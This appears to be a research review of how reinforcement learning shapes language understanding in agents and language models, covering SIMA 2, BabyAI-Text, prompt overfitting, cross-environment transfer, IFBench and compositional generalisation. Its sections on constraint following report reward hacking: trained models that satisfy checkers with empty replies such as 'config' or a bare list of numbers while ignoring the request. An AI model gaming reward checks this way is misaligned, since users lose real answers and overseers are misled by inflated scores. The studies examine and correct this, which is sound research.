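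In live interaction, people tended to give weaker agents somewhat easier instructions, so success rates probably understate the difference between weak and strong agents. Human scores also vary, so they aren't a fixed standard. On the replayed situations, people averaged about 73%, partly because some struggled with the controls or judged others strictly, while experts could score nearly 100%.

### SIMA and SIMA 2

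DeepMind's next line of agents played commercial video games. SIMA, introduced in 2024, learned from recorded games that people had annotated. It controlled a keyboard and mouse and followed short instructions such as "Go to the campfire". Its image processing was pretrained, but it learned language from scratch, so its vocabulary was limited to the words in its annotations.

SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, built the successor on Gemini, Google's large language model, which also processes images. Training had three stages:

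1. Gemini was already pretrained on a vast amount of text and images.
2. The researchers trained it to imitate gameplay, using mostly human recordings. They added a smaller set of examples in which another Gemini model had written reasoning and dialogue to fit the actions, and kept some ordinary Gemini training data in the mix.
3. The agent practised by reinforcement on tasks whose results a program could check. People had suggested most of these tasks while exploring the games.

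On games used in training, SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA's success rate and came close to human performance. Pretraining alone would not have been enough, since without training on gameplay, the small Gemini model on which SIMA 2 is based succeeded in 3.2% of tasks, and a larger one in 7.0%. The researchers don't separate the contributions of imitation and reinforcement to SIMA 2's success.

They also tested both agents on two games kept out of training, the Viking survival game *ASKA* and *Minecraft*. SIMA 2 beat SIMA by more than ten percentage points in each. In *Minecraft*, SIMA 2 completed 26 of 50 kinds of task at least once, while SIMA completed only two. The tasks were hard for people too. Players new to the games succeeded in about 19% of a sample of *Minecraft* tasks and 32% of a sample from *ASKA*.

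SIMA could recognise a campfire in its training games but struggled to find one in *ASKA*, where campfires look different. SIMA 2 found one. It seems to have applied the word's meaning in a new setting, but Gemini, the model it is built on, had probably learned what campfires look like long before it played a game. *Minecraft* is an even weaker test of what the agent learned from gameplay, because so much has been written about it, while *ASKA* only became available in 2024.

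The evidence on unfamiliar instructions consists of examples without success rates. SIMA 2 followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay training was in English. When asked to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it worked out that this meant the red one. These abilities come from Gemini's pretraining, as *SIMA 2* acknowledges, so they don't show that reinforcement learning taught the agent any language.

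The main success rates also come from prepared tasks rather than conversations. In a less formal test, the researchers guided SIMA 2 through the first 15 to 20 minutes of *The Gunk*, another game it had never played. They report what it achieved but not how many instructions it needed or misunderstood.

SIMA 2 could also improve without more human recordings. One Gemini model suggested tasks in *ASKA*, another scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on the results. On a fixed set of tasks, the original agent passed the threshold of 50 on fewer than a quarter, while later versions passed it on all of them. The same model scored both the training attempts and the final ones, so the agent may partly have learned to get high scores from that model rather than to do the tasks better. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in a separate test, where people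 guided an agent trained this way through the game, it got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

### Asking questions and accepting corrections

An agent that misunderstands can recover if it asks a question or changes course when someone corrects it. DeepMind says MIA and SIMA 2 can both ask clarifying questions, but *SIMA 2* doesn't report how often the agent asks when it should, or whether it uses the answer. Liu and colleagues hid the task from language-model agents and told them they could ask about it, but many of the agents usually acted without asking.

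DeepMind's work with human judgments shows why reinforcement may not teach this skill. The people marking the recordings were told to count a relevant question, such as "The white or the red one?", as progress, so the agent could earn a reward for asking. But it practised with replayed recordings of setters, who couldn't hear the question, so it could learn how to use an answer only from the human conversations it imitated. The setter couldn't answer in the test with replayed situations either, because the setter did nothing after the agent took over.

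The researchers also had solvers practice with a second agent that had learned to imitate human setters and could respond to what the solver did. These solvers did as well in live sessions as those trained with recordings, but worse on the replayed situations that people had designed to be difficult.

In *Language Grounding in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Goal-Oriented Robotics*, Röder (2026) used reinforcement learning to train simulated robots to respond to corrections. The robots' instructions came from a formal grammar. Röder distinguishes three causes of misunderstanding: the instruction is ambiguous, the speaker says something unintended, or the speaker and the robot have different background knowledge. In each case, the robot has to reconsider the original instruction in light of the speaker's correction.

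Like Zhang and colleagues with their Craftax agent, Röder counts a failed attempt at one instruction as a success at another instruction, which a network writes to match what the robot did. Röder extends this to corrections, so if a robot told to fetch the red cube brings the green one, adding "no, the green one" turns the attempt into an example of a successful correction. Röder reports that generating these corrections significantly improved learning.

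This is evidence that reinforcement on a synthetic language can teach an agent to revise its reading of an instruction. But in a room with two objects, an agent could use a shortcut, responding to any correction by switching to the other object without understanding the words. A convincing test would include at least three objects, so that "no, the green one" and "no, the blue one" call for different actions. It would also include corrections that depend on the first instruction. After "no, the green one," the agent should go to the green cube if the speaker first asked for a cube, and to the green ball if the speaker first asked for a ball.

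## Do language models trained by reinforcement in artificial worlds carry the skill elsewhere?

SIMA 2 could follow instructions in French because Gemini, the model inside it, had learned French before it played a game. An agent like this doesn't have to learn what "red" means from reward, so the question becomes how reinforcement fine-tuning affects the language it already knows. Fine-tuning may preserve that knowledge and add skill at a task. It may narrow the knowledge, so that the model handles only the wordings and formats that earned reward. Or it may extend the knowledge, by connecting a phrase like "two steps forward" to what happens when the model acts. Any of the three could produce a high score in the training world, so researchers compare the model before and after training, both in that world and outside it.

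### The same world in different words

Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, made an early comparison of this kind. They built BabyAI-Text, a version of BabyAI that describes the agent's view in sentences, such as one saying that a yellow box is two steps left and one step forward. Their agent was Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters:

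1. The model receives a prompt that lists the possible actions, the goal and the latest observations.
2. It calculates how likely each action phrase, such as "turn left", is to come next. These likelihoods become its chances of taking each action.
3. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the whole model.

Training raised success on a mixture of tasks from 0.11 to 0.89, while a version that kept almost none of the pretraining reached only 0.17. Carta and colleagues then changed the words while keeping the environment the same.

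| Change | Before training | After training | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| New nouns for objects | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Invented words for objects and colours | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Synonyms for actions | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| "Go to" tasks with French action names | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| "Go to" tasks entirely in French | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

(The paper's main text reports a 13% drop for invented words, which doesn't match the 0.88 in its table.)

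The results for nouns are weak evidence of whether the agent learned word meanings because, as in ALFWorld, the same names appeared in the instruction and the observations. An agent told to go to a "faze dax" could find it by matching text, though it still had to understand the description of where the object was.

The results for actions suggest that training narrowed what the model could do. Carta and colleagues interpret the rise from 0.02 to 0.12 with synonyms as evidence that learning one word also helped with its synonyms, but random actions would have scored slightly higher. With French action names, training made the model worse.

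Reward can teach a model that knows English to use action names as codes, regardless of their usual meanings. When Carta and colleagues swapped the effects of "turn left" and "turn right", the model started badly but then learned about as fast as it did with the normal meanings.

### Prompt overfitting

An agent can also come to depend on the layout of its prompt. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, tested this with four formats that contained the same information:

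- the possible actions, goal, observation and inventory, each on its own line
- the same parts in a different order
- the same parts between tags that mark where each begins and ends
- a paragraph of ordinary prose

Prompt overfitting means that a trained model does significantly better with the prompt format used in training than with another. The models studied were trained in BabyAI-Text and in TWC, a text game about tidying a house.

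After training on the first format alone, two sizes of Flan-T5 succeeded in over 90% of TWC tasks with that format. In both worlds, changing the format lowered success by more than 30% in some cases. Larger models had the same problem in TWC. Llama 7B scored 0.90 with its training format and between 0.72 and 0.79 with the others.

Aissi and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to train on all four formats. The other was to train on the first format but add a contrastive loss, a penalty that pushes the model to represent the same situation similarly in every format. For each comparison, the penalty is:

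max(d_same − d_different + 1, 0)

Here d_same is the distance between the model's representations of the same situation in two formats, and d_different is the distance between its representations of two situations in the same format. The penalty is zero when d_same is at least 1 less than d_different. The table shows average success across the four formats.

| Model and world | No training | One format | Four formats | One format and contrastive loss |
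|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 78M, TWC | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Flan-T5 780M, TWC | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Flan-T5 78M, BabyAI-Text | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Flan-T5 780M, BabyAI-Text | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Even training on a single format often helped with the others. The 780M model averaged 0.83 in TWC across all four formats. Even if it scored a perfect 1.00 with its training format, it must have averaged at least 0.77 with the other three, about twice the untrained model's score. Some of the model's skill at tidying a house therefore carried over to other formats, although some did not.

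The contrastive loss had an advantage in this comparison because it used all four formats during training. A fairer test compares it with training on four formats, using a fifth format that no model had seen. On that format in TWC, the 78M model scored 0.92 with the contrastive loss and 0.77 after training on four formats. The 780M model scored 0.86 and 0.80, respectively.

The models' internal representations help explain the difference. In the untrained 78M model, representations of different situations in the same format had a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Representations of the same situation in different formats had a similarity of only 0.38. Training on four formats barely changed either figure, so the model seems to have learned each format separately. With the contrastive loss, the first figure fell to 0.91 and the second rose to 0.81.

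Aissi and colleagues also asked the model questions about household tasks. Its accuracy at counting objects was 9% before training, 13% after training on one format, 25% after training on four, and 52% with the contrastive loss. They take this as a sign that the model understood the environment better. But the questions were in an unfamiliar format, so a model that was less sensitive to format might have answered more of them correctly without understanding the environment any better.

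Newer models still have this weakness. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, studied models that learn by reinforcement to call software tools, such as a weather forecast. If a tool always has the same name, a model makes the same calls and earns the same reward whether it reads the tool's description or only recognises the name. Interface changes that were absent from training lowered accuracy by nearly 25%.

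To reduce this dependence, Tajdini and colleagues replaced the tools' names with neutral labels and showed the model two versions of each tool list. The second had new labels, a different order and an inferior copy of each tool. They penalised the model when its probabilities of choosing equivalent tools differed between the two lists. This recovered 10.5% of accuracy under new changes to the interface and did not lower accuracy with the original one.

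### Training in one environment and testing in five

These experiments changed how a world was presented. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, also changed the world itself. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in one of five text environments, and then tested each model in all five. The environments were BabyAI, ALFWorld, WebShop, TextCraft (a game about crafting items) and SearchQA (where the agent uses a search engine to answer questions).

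During training, a model made eight attempts at each task, and the algorithm reinforced the behaviour in attempts that received more reward than the group's average. The table shows the 7B model's scores. The last column is the average change, in points, across the four environments not used in training.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
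| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

Training in BabyAI raised the BabyAI score from 67.0 to 88.8 but cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. The WebShop drop accounts for all of the BabyAI model's average loss in unfamiliar environments, since the model gained 1.8 points on average in the other three. The model's average also excludes BabyAI, where the other four models gained between 5.9 and 13.3 points, so the last column somewhat exaggerates how much worse BabyAI is as a training environment.

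After the 3B model trained in BabyAI, its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, while its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5. Training in TextCraft gave the 7B model its largest average gain elsewhere but slightly lowered the 3B model's average. These results support small and variable transfer, though they are not enough to rank the environments firmly. The scores average eight attempts per task, which doesn't measure how much results would vary if the models were trained again.

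Transfer within BabyAI was much stronger. Xi and colleagues divided its tasks into easy and hard ones by how often the original 7B model succeeded. Training on the easy tasks alone raised that model's score on the hard ones from 47.9 to 76.1, close to the 77.9 it reached when trained on the hard tasks. Training on the easy tasks first and then the hard ones raised the score to 82.9.

The hard tasks had the same kinds of observations and actions as the easy ones, so a model could improve by learning how to move around. They were not called hard because their instructions contained new words or combinations. The 3B model, for example, took an average of 10.8 turns in BabyAI before training and 4.2 after training on easy tasks. This is useful generalisation, but not evidence that the model had become better at understanding language.

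### Why BabyAI training hurt WebShop performance

Xi and colleagues suggest that the 7B model had come to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI shows at every turn. The other four environments don't provide this list, and the model struggled to produce valid actions without it. More generally, they argue that transfer depends on how much background knowledge an environment requires and on the format of its observations and actions.

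This explanation fits some of the results. Training in SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, and both environments involve searching. In one example, the original model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box, while the trained model searched for the key details.

Other results are harder to explain. The 3B model trained with the same list of actions but got better at WebShop. Xi and colleagues also say that agents transfer poorly to ALFWorld because it has strict rules about valid actions and rewards only complete success. But TextCraft has the same features, and scores there usually rose. They note that transfer may also be poor because ALFWorld responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens", so an agent can't tell what it did wrong.

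Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found less transfer with Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it in WebShop, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld or Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In their main comparison of all four, average success fell in every environment a model hadn't trained in. Their starting model had already learned from examples from three of the environments, so it may have had fewer basic mistakes left to correct than Xi and colleagues' models.

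The model trained on Sokoban's abstract grid kept more of its ability elsewhere than the one trained in ALFWorld's simulated household, so realism did not explain which training worked best. Liu and colleagues suggest that long observations and demanding plans matter more, though they acknowledge that four environments are too few to settle the question.

They tested the first idea by adding irrelevant text to the observations, such as a household monitor that displays a random shop page. After training in WebShop with such additions, the model scored 25.8% in ALFWorld, compared with 17.0% after training without them and 21.9% before training. An agent that has to pick out the relevant facts may depend less on where they usually appear in the prompt.

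Written reasoning also helped. When Liu and colleagues trained the model on household tasks in ALFWorld and let it reason before acting, it succeeded in 30.5% of shopping tasks in WebShop. The version without reasoning still did well in ALFWorld, but it could no longer use much of what it had known about shopping and succeeded in 1.0% of the WebShop tasks.

### Training in several environments

Training in a second environment can repair some of the damage from the first. After training in BabyAI and then WebShop, Xi and colleagues' 7B model scored 83.6 in WebShop and 90.7 in BabyAI. In the opposite order, it scored 86.4 in WebShop and 87.7 in BabyAI. The model could therefore still learn WebShop after BabyAI training had lowered its score there to 10.3, and it kept its WebShop skill when it practised WebShop first.

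Models lost skills more easily when they had gained them indirectly. Training in TextCraft raised a model's WebShop score to 38.3 without any practice in WebShop, but further training in BabyAI lowered it to 23.0. A model that trained in SearchQA before BabyAI still scored 44.4 in WebShop, perhaps because its practice with searching protected the skill that WebShop needs.

The order in which a model trains on different environments can affect how well it does in one it has never practised. A model trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft, compared with 25.0 when the order was reversed. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI, with its detailed feedback, works better as an easy first stage.

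They also trained models in all five environments, either one after another or with the tasks mixed together. Both methods gave good results throughout, with similar final scores. Because this left no unfamiliar environment for testing, the results show that one model can learn five interfaces but don't show whether it could handle a new one.

### Separating language from the interface

Moving a model from BabyAI to WebShop changes the instructions, the form of the observations, the available actions, the knowledge required and the goal all at once. A lower score could mean that the model no longer understands a shopping request, or that it understands the request but types a command the site doesn't accept.

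In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the actions in 16 environments without changing the tasks, the observations or the descriptions of what each action does. AgentLM-14B had learned from demonstrations in environments including WebShop. On WebShop, it scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with meaningless symbols. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, scored 46.0, 56.4 and 50.5.

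The effect of renaming depended on the environment. In BabyAI, a Qwen3-8B model trained on demonstrations scored 79.9 with the original names, 79.6 with synonyms and 84.2 with symbols. GPT-5-mini, which didn't have this training, fell from 36.2 to 1.3 in WebShop with symbols, so new names can also make a task harder for an untrained model. Gu and colleagues trained their models by imitation, so the experiment doesn't show how much reinforcement would have narrowed the models' skills.

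A better experiment would keep the world fixed and vary the language and the interface separately:

1. Use one world, such as BabyAI-Text, with the same rooms, tasks and rewards throughout.
2. Prepare two sets of instructions, one from templates and one written by people. Keep the original object names in the observations, so that an agent can't follow a human instruction just by matching words.
3. Prepare two interfaces. The second has new action names, a different layout and no list of available actions at each turn, but the opening prompt explains every action.
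4. Train a model by reinforcement with template instructions and the original interface. Repeat the training from several random starts.
5. Test the model before and after training on all four combinations of instructions and interface.

If S is the success rate, the gain from training with instructions w and interface i is:

G(w, i) = S_after(w, i) − S_before(w, i)

The share of the gain that carries over to human language is G(human, original) / G(template, original). The share that carries over to the new interface is G(template, new) / G(template, original). G subtracts the score before training because a change in language or interface may make the task harder for any model.

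In Kim and colleagues' ALFWorld tests, about 16% of the gain from StraTA training remained when synonyms replaced the original object words. In Carta and colleagues' test, success rose by 0.78 with the original action names and by 0.10 with synonyms, so about 13% of the gain carried over to a new interface. These rough figures come from different models and worlds, so we can't tell from them which change does more harm, but they suggest that training can tie a model's skill to both the object words and the interface it was trained on.

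Testing the fourth combination, human instructions with the new interface, would show whether the two problems add up or make each other worse. The tests would also need rooms where several objects share a colour or shape, and instructions that name different targets in the same room, to detect models that ignore their instructions.

A smaller experiment could test Xi and colleagues' explanation for the drop in WebShop scores. They could give both the original model and their BabyAI-trained model a list of valid actions at every WebShop turn. If the two models then scored about the same, the BabyAI-trained model could probably still interpret shopping requests and would have lost only the habit of finding valid actions without a list.

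## Does reinforcement on generated instructions teach models to follow new kinds of instruction?

A program can generate instructions without a world like BabyAI's by taking an ordinary request, such as "write a recipe for tiramisu", and adding a constraint from a template, such as a limit of N sentences. Another short program counts the sentences in the reply and sets the reward. Training on such instructions may teach a language model to obey constraints in general, or only the ones in the training templates.

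### From 25 templates to 58 new ones

IFEval, the most popular test of instruction following, has 25 constraint templates. By mid-2025 many models scored above 80% on it, including some with only 2 billion parameters. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second benchmark, IFBench, with 58 new templates. One requires two statements for every question, and another requires each word of the reply to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. Most of the 300 test instructions add such constraints to requests that people had sent to a chatbot. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

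Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's templates. But they also chose challenging constraints for IFBench, so some of the gap may be because IFBench is harder. Their training experiment is more informative. They wrote 29 more templates, combined them with IFEval's 25, and attached one or more constraints to each request. An 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 family wrote 16 replies to each resulting instruction. Replies that satisfied more constraints earned more reward, and training made such replies more likely.

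| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| IFBench constraints on words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| IFBench constraints on sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general quality, rated by a language model) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 84.3 | 83.2 |

Training removed 59% of the model's failures on IFEval, whose templates it had practised, and 26% of those on IFBench, whose templates were new to it. The model had therefore learned something that applied beyond the training templates, although some IFBench templates closely resemble them. Both the training set and IFBench ask for a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence. One training template asks for a palindrome, and an IFBench template asks for ten. Another training template forbids any repeated word, while a similar one in IFBench allows a few repetitions.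 Pyatkin and colleagues don't report how much of the IFBench gain came from such similar templates.

More variety in training generally helped. Training on instructions with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on instructions with up to three, although neither test combines more than three. Removing all length or keyword constraints from training lowered IFEval scores the most, while removing those on letter case or format made almost no difference.

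Pyatkin and colleagues also varied the numbers in the templates. In one experiment, the limit on sentences was between 20 and 40 in training but between 1 and 20 in the test. Models trained on a different range from the test range did worse than models trained on the test range itself. Training on a wider range that included the test numbers worked as well, and often better. A model that had fully learned what "at most N sentences" requires shouldn't need practice with particular numbers. But many ordinary replies have fewer than 20 sentences, so a model could often earn the reward in training even if it ignored the limit.

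Reinforcement outperformed direct preference optimisation by much more on familiar templates than on new ones. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Both methods used the same instructions and checkers. On IFEval, which has familiar templates, reinforcement scored 89.7% and direct preference optimisation 79.7%. On IFBench, which has new ones, the scores were 30.6% and 29.3%.

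Written reasoning may help more with new templates. Pyatkin and colleagues also took Llama 3.1 8B before any assistant training and trained it to reason before answering. It scored 54.1% on IFBench, almost ten points more than the Tülu model, but four points less on IFEval. The researchers also let it write much longer replies, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

### Satisfying the constraint but neglecting the request

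The AlpacaEval score probably fell because the checkers tested only the constraints. One instruction asked for the most profitable discount for a flower shop, in a response of at least 972 words with certain keywords and highlighted sections. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold and never worked out the discount, which is an example of reward hacking, where a model earns reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

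In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in leading models. Three language models rated from 1 to 10 how well each reply answered the request, ignoring the constraint. Models that satisfied more of IFBench's constraints tended to give worse answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reply to one request scored 9.33 when there was no constraint. When the reply also had to include exactly five numbers, the model wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This satisfied the constraint but scored 2.00. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, nevertheless uses only IFBench's constraint scores to assess instruction following.

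Because a pattern across models doesn't show that reinforcement caused the problem, Yoon and colleagues compared three published OLMo 3 models with their versions from just before reinforcement. In each pair, the later version satisfied more constraints but answered requests less well. That reinforcement also covered other tasks, so they ran a more direct test by training models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on Pyatkin and colleagues' instructions. The table shows average IFBench results for five set-ups, including CALIF, the remedy Yoon and colleagues propose.

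| Training | Constraints satisfied | Quality of the answer (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Reward from the checker alone | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| Reward with CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

One instruction was to explain some code without using any word more than five times. Before training, a model gave a good explanation within that limit. After training with the checker alone, its entire reply was "config", which also satisfied the limit.

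Some loss of quality may be unavoidable, because the judges compared replies with the request alone and an odd constraint can make even the best possible answer worse. But average quality also fell by 1.26 points on instructions whose constraints a model satisfied both before and after training. The constraint can't explain that decline, because the model had already satisfied it with a better answer.

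Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. For a request x, a constraint c and a reply y:

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) · p(y | x)

The checker covers the first factor, whether the reply satisfies the constraint. It leaves out the second, how likely the reply would be if the model had received only the request. "Config" is a very unlikely reply to a request for an explanation. CALIF adds this second factor in a limited form:

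1. Before training, the starting model answers each request once with the constraint and once without it.
2. The method calculates how likely each answer is given the request alone, as an average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). The answer written with the constraint sets a lower limit, the other an upper limit.
3. During training, a reply between the limits earns the checker's reward plus 0.1, provided that it satisfies at least one constraint. A reply below the lower limit earns only the checker's reward, and one above the upper limit earns nothing.

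Suppose the limits are −1.5 and −0.9. A reply that satisfies every constraint earns 1 if its average is −5, 1.1 if it is −1.2, and 0 if it is −0.5.

The upper limit prevents another shortcut. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded one model for more likely replies, its average reply grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became repetitive, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

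CALIF preserved answer quality but kept only 43% of the gain in satisfied constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues' earlier remedy, an additional reward from a model trained on human preferences, had a similar trade-off. It raised their model's AlpacaEval score from 21.3 to 31.6 but lowered its IFBench score from 44.6 to 30.

Yoon and colleagues also used three benchmarks with broader requirements, such as meaning and usefulness, which a short program can't check. Across five set-ups and nine measures, CALIF improved on the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the checker's reward alone improved on it in only 14. CALIF also beat the checker's reward alone in 41 comparisons, and the four exceptions all concerned format, the measure closest to the training constraints. For these small models, training on checkable constraints alone helped with other checkable constraints but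 usually made broader instruction-following worse.

### Functions with meaningless names

Tests in ordinary English can't establish whether a combination is new to a model, because nobody knows exactly what was in its pretraining data. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by using 25 functions that change a string of characters. The functions have meaningless names, so a model can't infer what they do from the names alone. For example, func_15 puts brackets around each character, and func_16 removes any character that repeats the one before it.

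The order of these two functions matters for the string "aab":

1. In func_15(func_16("aab")), the inner function comes first and shortens the string to "ab". The outer function then gives «a»«b».
2. In func_16(func_15("aab")), the brackets come first and give «a»«a»«b». No character now repeats the one before it, so func_16 changes nothing.

A model that had learned both functions but ignored their order would treat the two expressions alike, much as an agent that has learned only single words can't tell which of two objects to move.

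The input also has to be one whose output changes if the functions are applied in the other order or one is skipped. Both orders turn "ab" into «a»«b», and so does func_15 alone. If six letters are chosen at random from the alphabet, there is an 82% chance that no letter repeats the one before it, so a model that skipped func_16 in the first expression would usually still be right.

Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the individual functions. The model worked out examples with the definitions in view, then trained on its own correct answers with the definitions removed. The researchers then divided the functions into two groups, trained the model further with one group, and tested it on compositions of functions from the other.

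| Further training | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on single functions | under 25% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Reward on compositions of two functions | 64% | about 30% | about 15% |

Training the model to imitate its own correct answers to two-function problems worked much less well, reaching 15% on new compositions of two functions and at most 2.6% on compositions of three. Training with reward on two-function problems had therefore taught the model something that extended to other functions and deeper compositions.

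The extension was only partial. The model solved about 30% of three-function problems, but it would have solved 73% if it had applied each function correctly 90% of the time and its errors had been independent. In a language model's classification of the answers, more than half of the failures before this training came from ignoring the composition. After training, that error disappeared, and most failures came from mistakes in single functions. Such mistakes may be more common in compositions because some functions give the next one a much longer string to process.

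The test functions may also have been less new than they seem. The 25 functions include three pairs of identical functions with different names, such as two that rotate a string. If Yuan and colleagues put one of a pair in each group, the model had already practised composing that operation.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, so the model's success didn't depend on such overlaps alone. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of puzzles with three numbers. It solved about 20% after reward on single string functions and 35% after reward that included two-function compositions, though none of this reward came from Countdown. A model that had practised string compositions but never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

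### What has to come first

Transfer was much weaker in *OMEGA*, a study of mathematical problems by Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025). The researchers generated problems from 40 templates and rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for using two skills separately. In one pair, the skills were finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial, and the combined test asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. After training, the model was much better at the separate skills but still failed almost every problem that required both.

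Yuan and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training problems never required combining skills. Their own model also failed at deeper compositions when it had practised only single functions. But the tests also differ in how much they tell the model. An expression such as func_15(func_16(x)) states which skills to use and in what order, whereas in OMEGA the model has to work this out for itself.

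*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. In one task, models apply a sequence of operations to a list. For example, if the list is [1, 2, 3] and positions are counted from 0, inserting 4 at position 2 gives [1, 2, 4, 3], deleting the item at position 0 then gives [2, 4, 3], and inserting 5 at position 1 gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Models rewarded for single operations often improved at those but gained little on sequences. Models rewarded for sequences improved on them and did about as well on single operations.

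Both groups trained for the same number of steps, but the group trained on sequences had more practice because each sequence contains several operations. The extra practice can't fully explain the difference. In the hardest task, which required merging results from separate branches of a calculation, all the models performed single operations almost perfectly. Even so, the scores of models trained only on single operations fell to nearly zero on larger combined problems.

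Practice on combinations also helps with ordinary maths problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems in pairs, so that solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% after this training and 40.3% after training on the original problems. Results also depend on how the parts are combined. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that reinforcement on Countdown helped models handle more numbers and expressions of unfamiliar shapes, but the models remained unreliable when the more complex part of an expression was on the right.

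Rewarding a model on combinations doesn't always work, however. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) first taught a small model to do arithmetic with arbitrary symbols in place of numbers. They then rewarded it for solving chains of three to five problems, in which later problems used earlier answers. The model improved substantially if its earlier training had included worked examples of two-problem chains, but not at all if it had seen only single problems.

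Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding. The results may differ because one model succeeded more often at the start. Yuan and colleagues' model began with two-function problems and could already solve some of them, while the other began with chains of at least three. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment, the model made eight attempts at each problem, and the algorithm learned by comparing their rewards. If each attempt had a 15% chance of success, at least one would succeed on 73% of problems. With a 1% chance, at least one would succeed on only 8% of problems. On the rest, all eight attempts would earn the same reward, so the model would learn nothing about how to succeed.

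*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that knowing the component skills also matters. Its questions about invented people required a model to combine memorised facts with facts in the prompt. One question asked for the occupation of the business partner of Global View's chief editor, which meant following three relations. Reward on such questions produced large gains if the model had first learned the two skills separately, by answering some questions from memory and others from the prompt. Reward added almost nothing if the model had instead learned from worked answers to combined questions.

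Before any reinforcement learning, the model trained on combined questions scored 90% on familiar chains of relations but only 18% on chains that included a relation missing from its training questions. This drop, which Cheng and colleagues emphasise, doesn't measure recombination alone, because those chains each contained a new relation. On new chains of familiar relations, the model scored 76%. The model that had learned the two skills separately scored 28% on those chains, so learning the skills was not enough without practice at combining them.

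Examples of combined operations are of little use if a model can solve them without combining anything. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) trained models to write programs that transform coloured grids, using 119 basic operations. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally gives the same result as rotating it by 180 degrees, so a model can solve that example with one operation. Recolouring and rotating a grid requires a combination because no single operation does both.

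An 8-billion-parameter model solved 0.6% of new two-step problems within 64 attempts after training on two-step programs that had one-step equivalents, and 18.3% after training on programs that didn't. The 18.3% fell to 6.9% when the researchers didn't choose the examples of inputs and outputs to rule out simpler programs. Such examples are like the string "ab", from which one can't tell whether a model has applied func_16.

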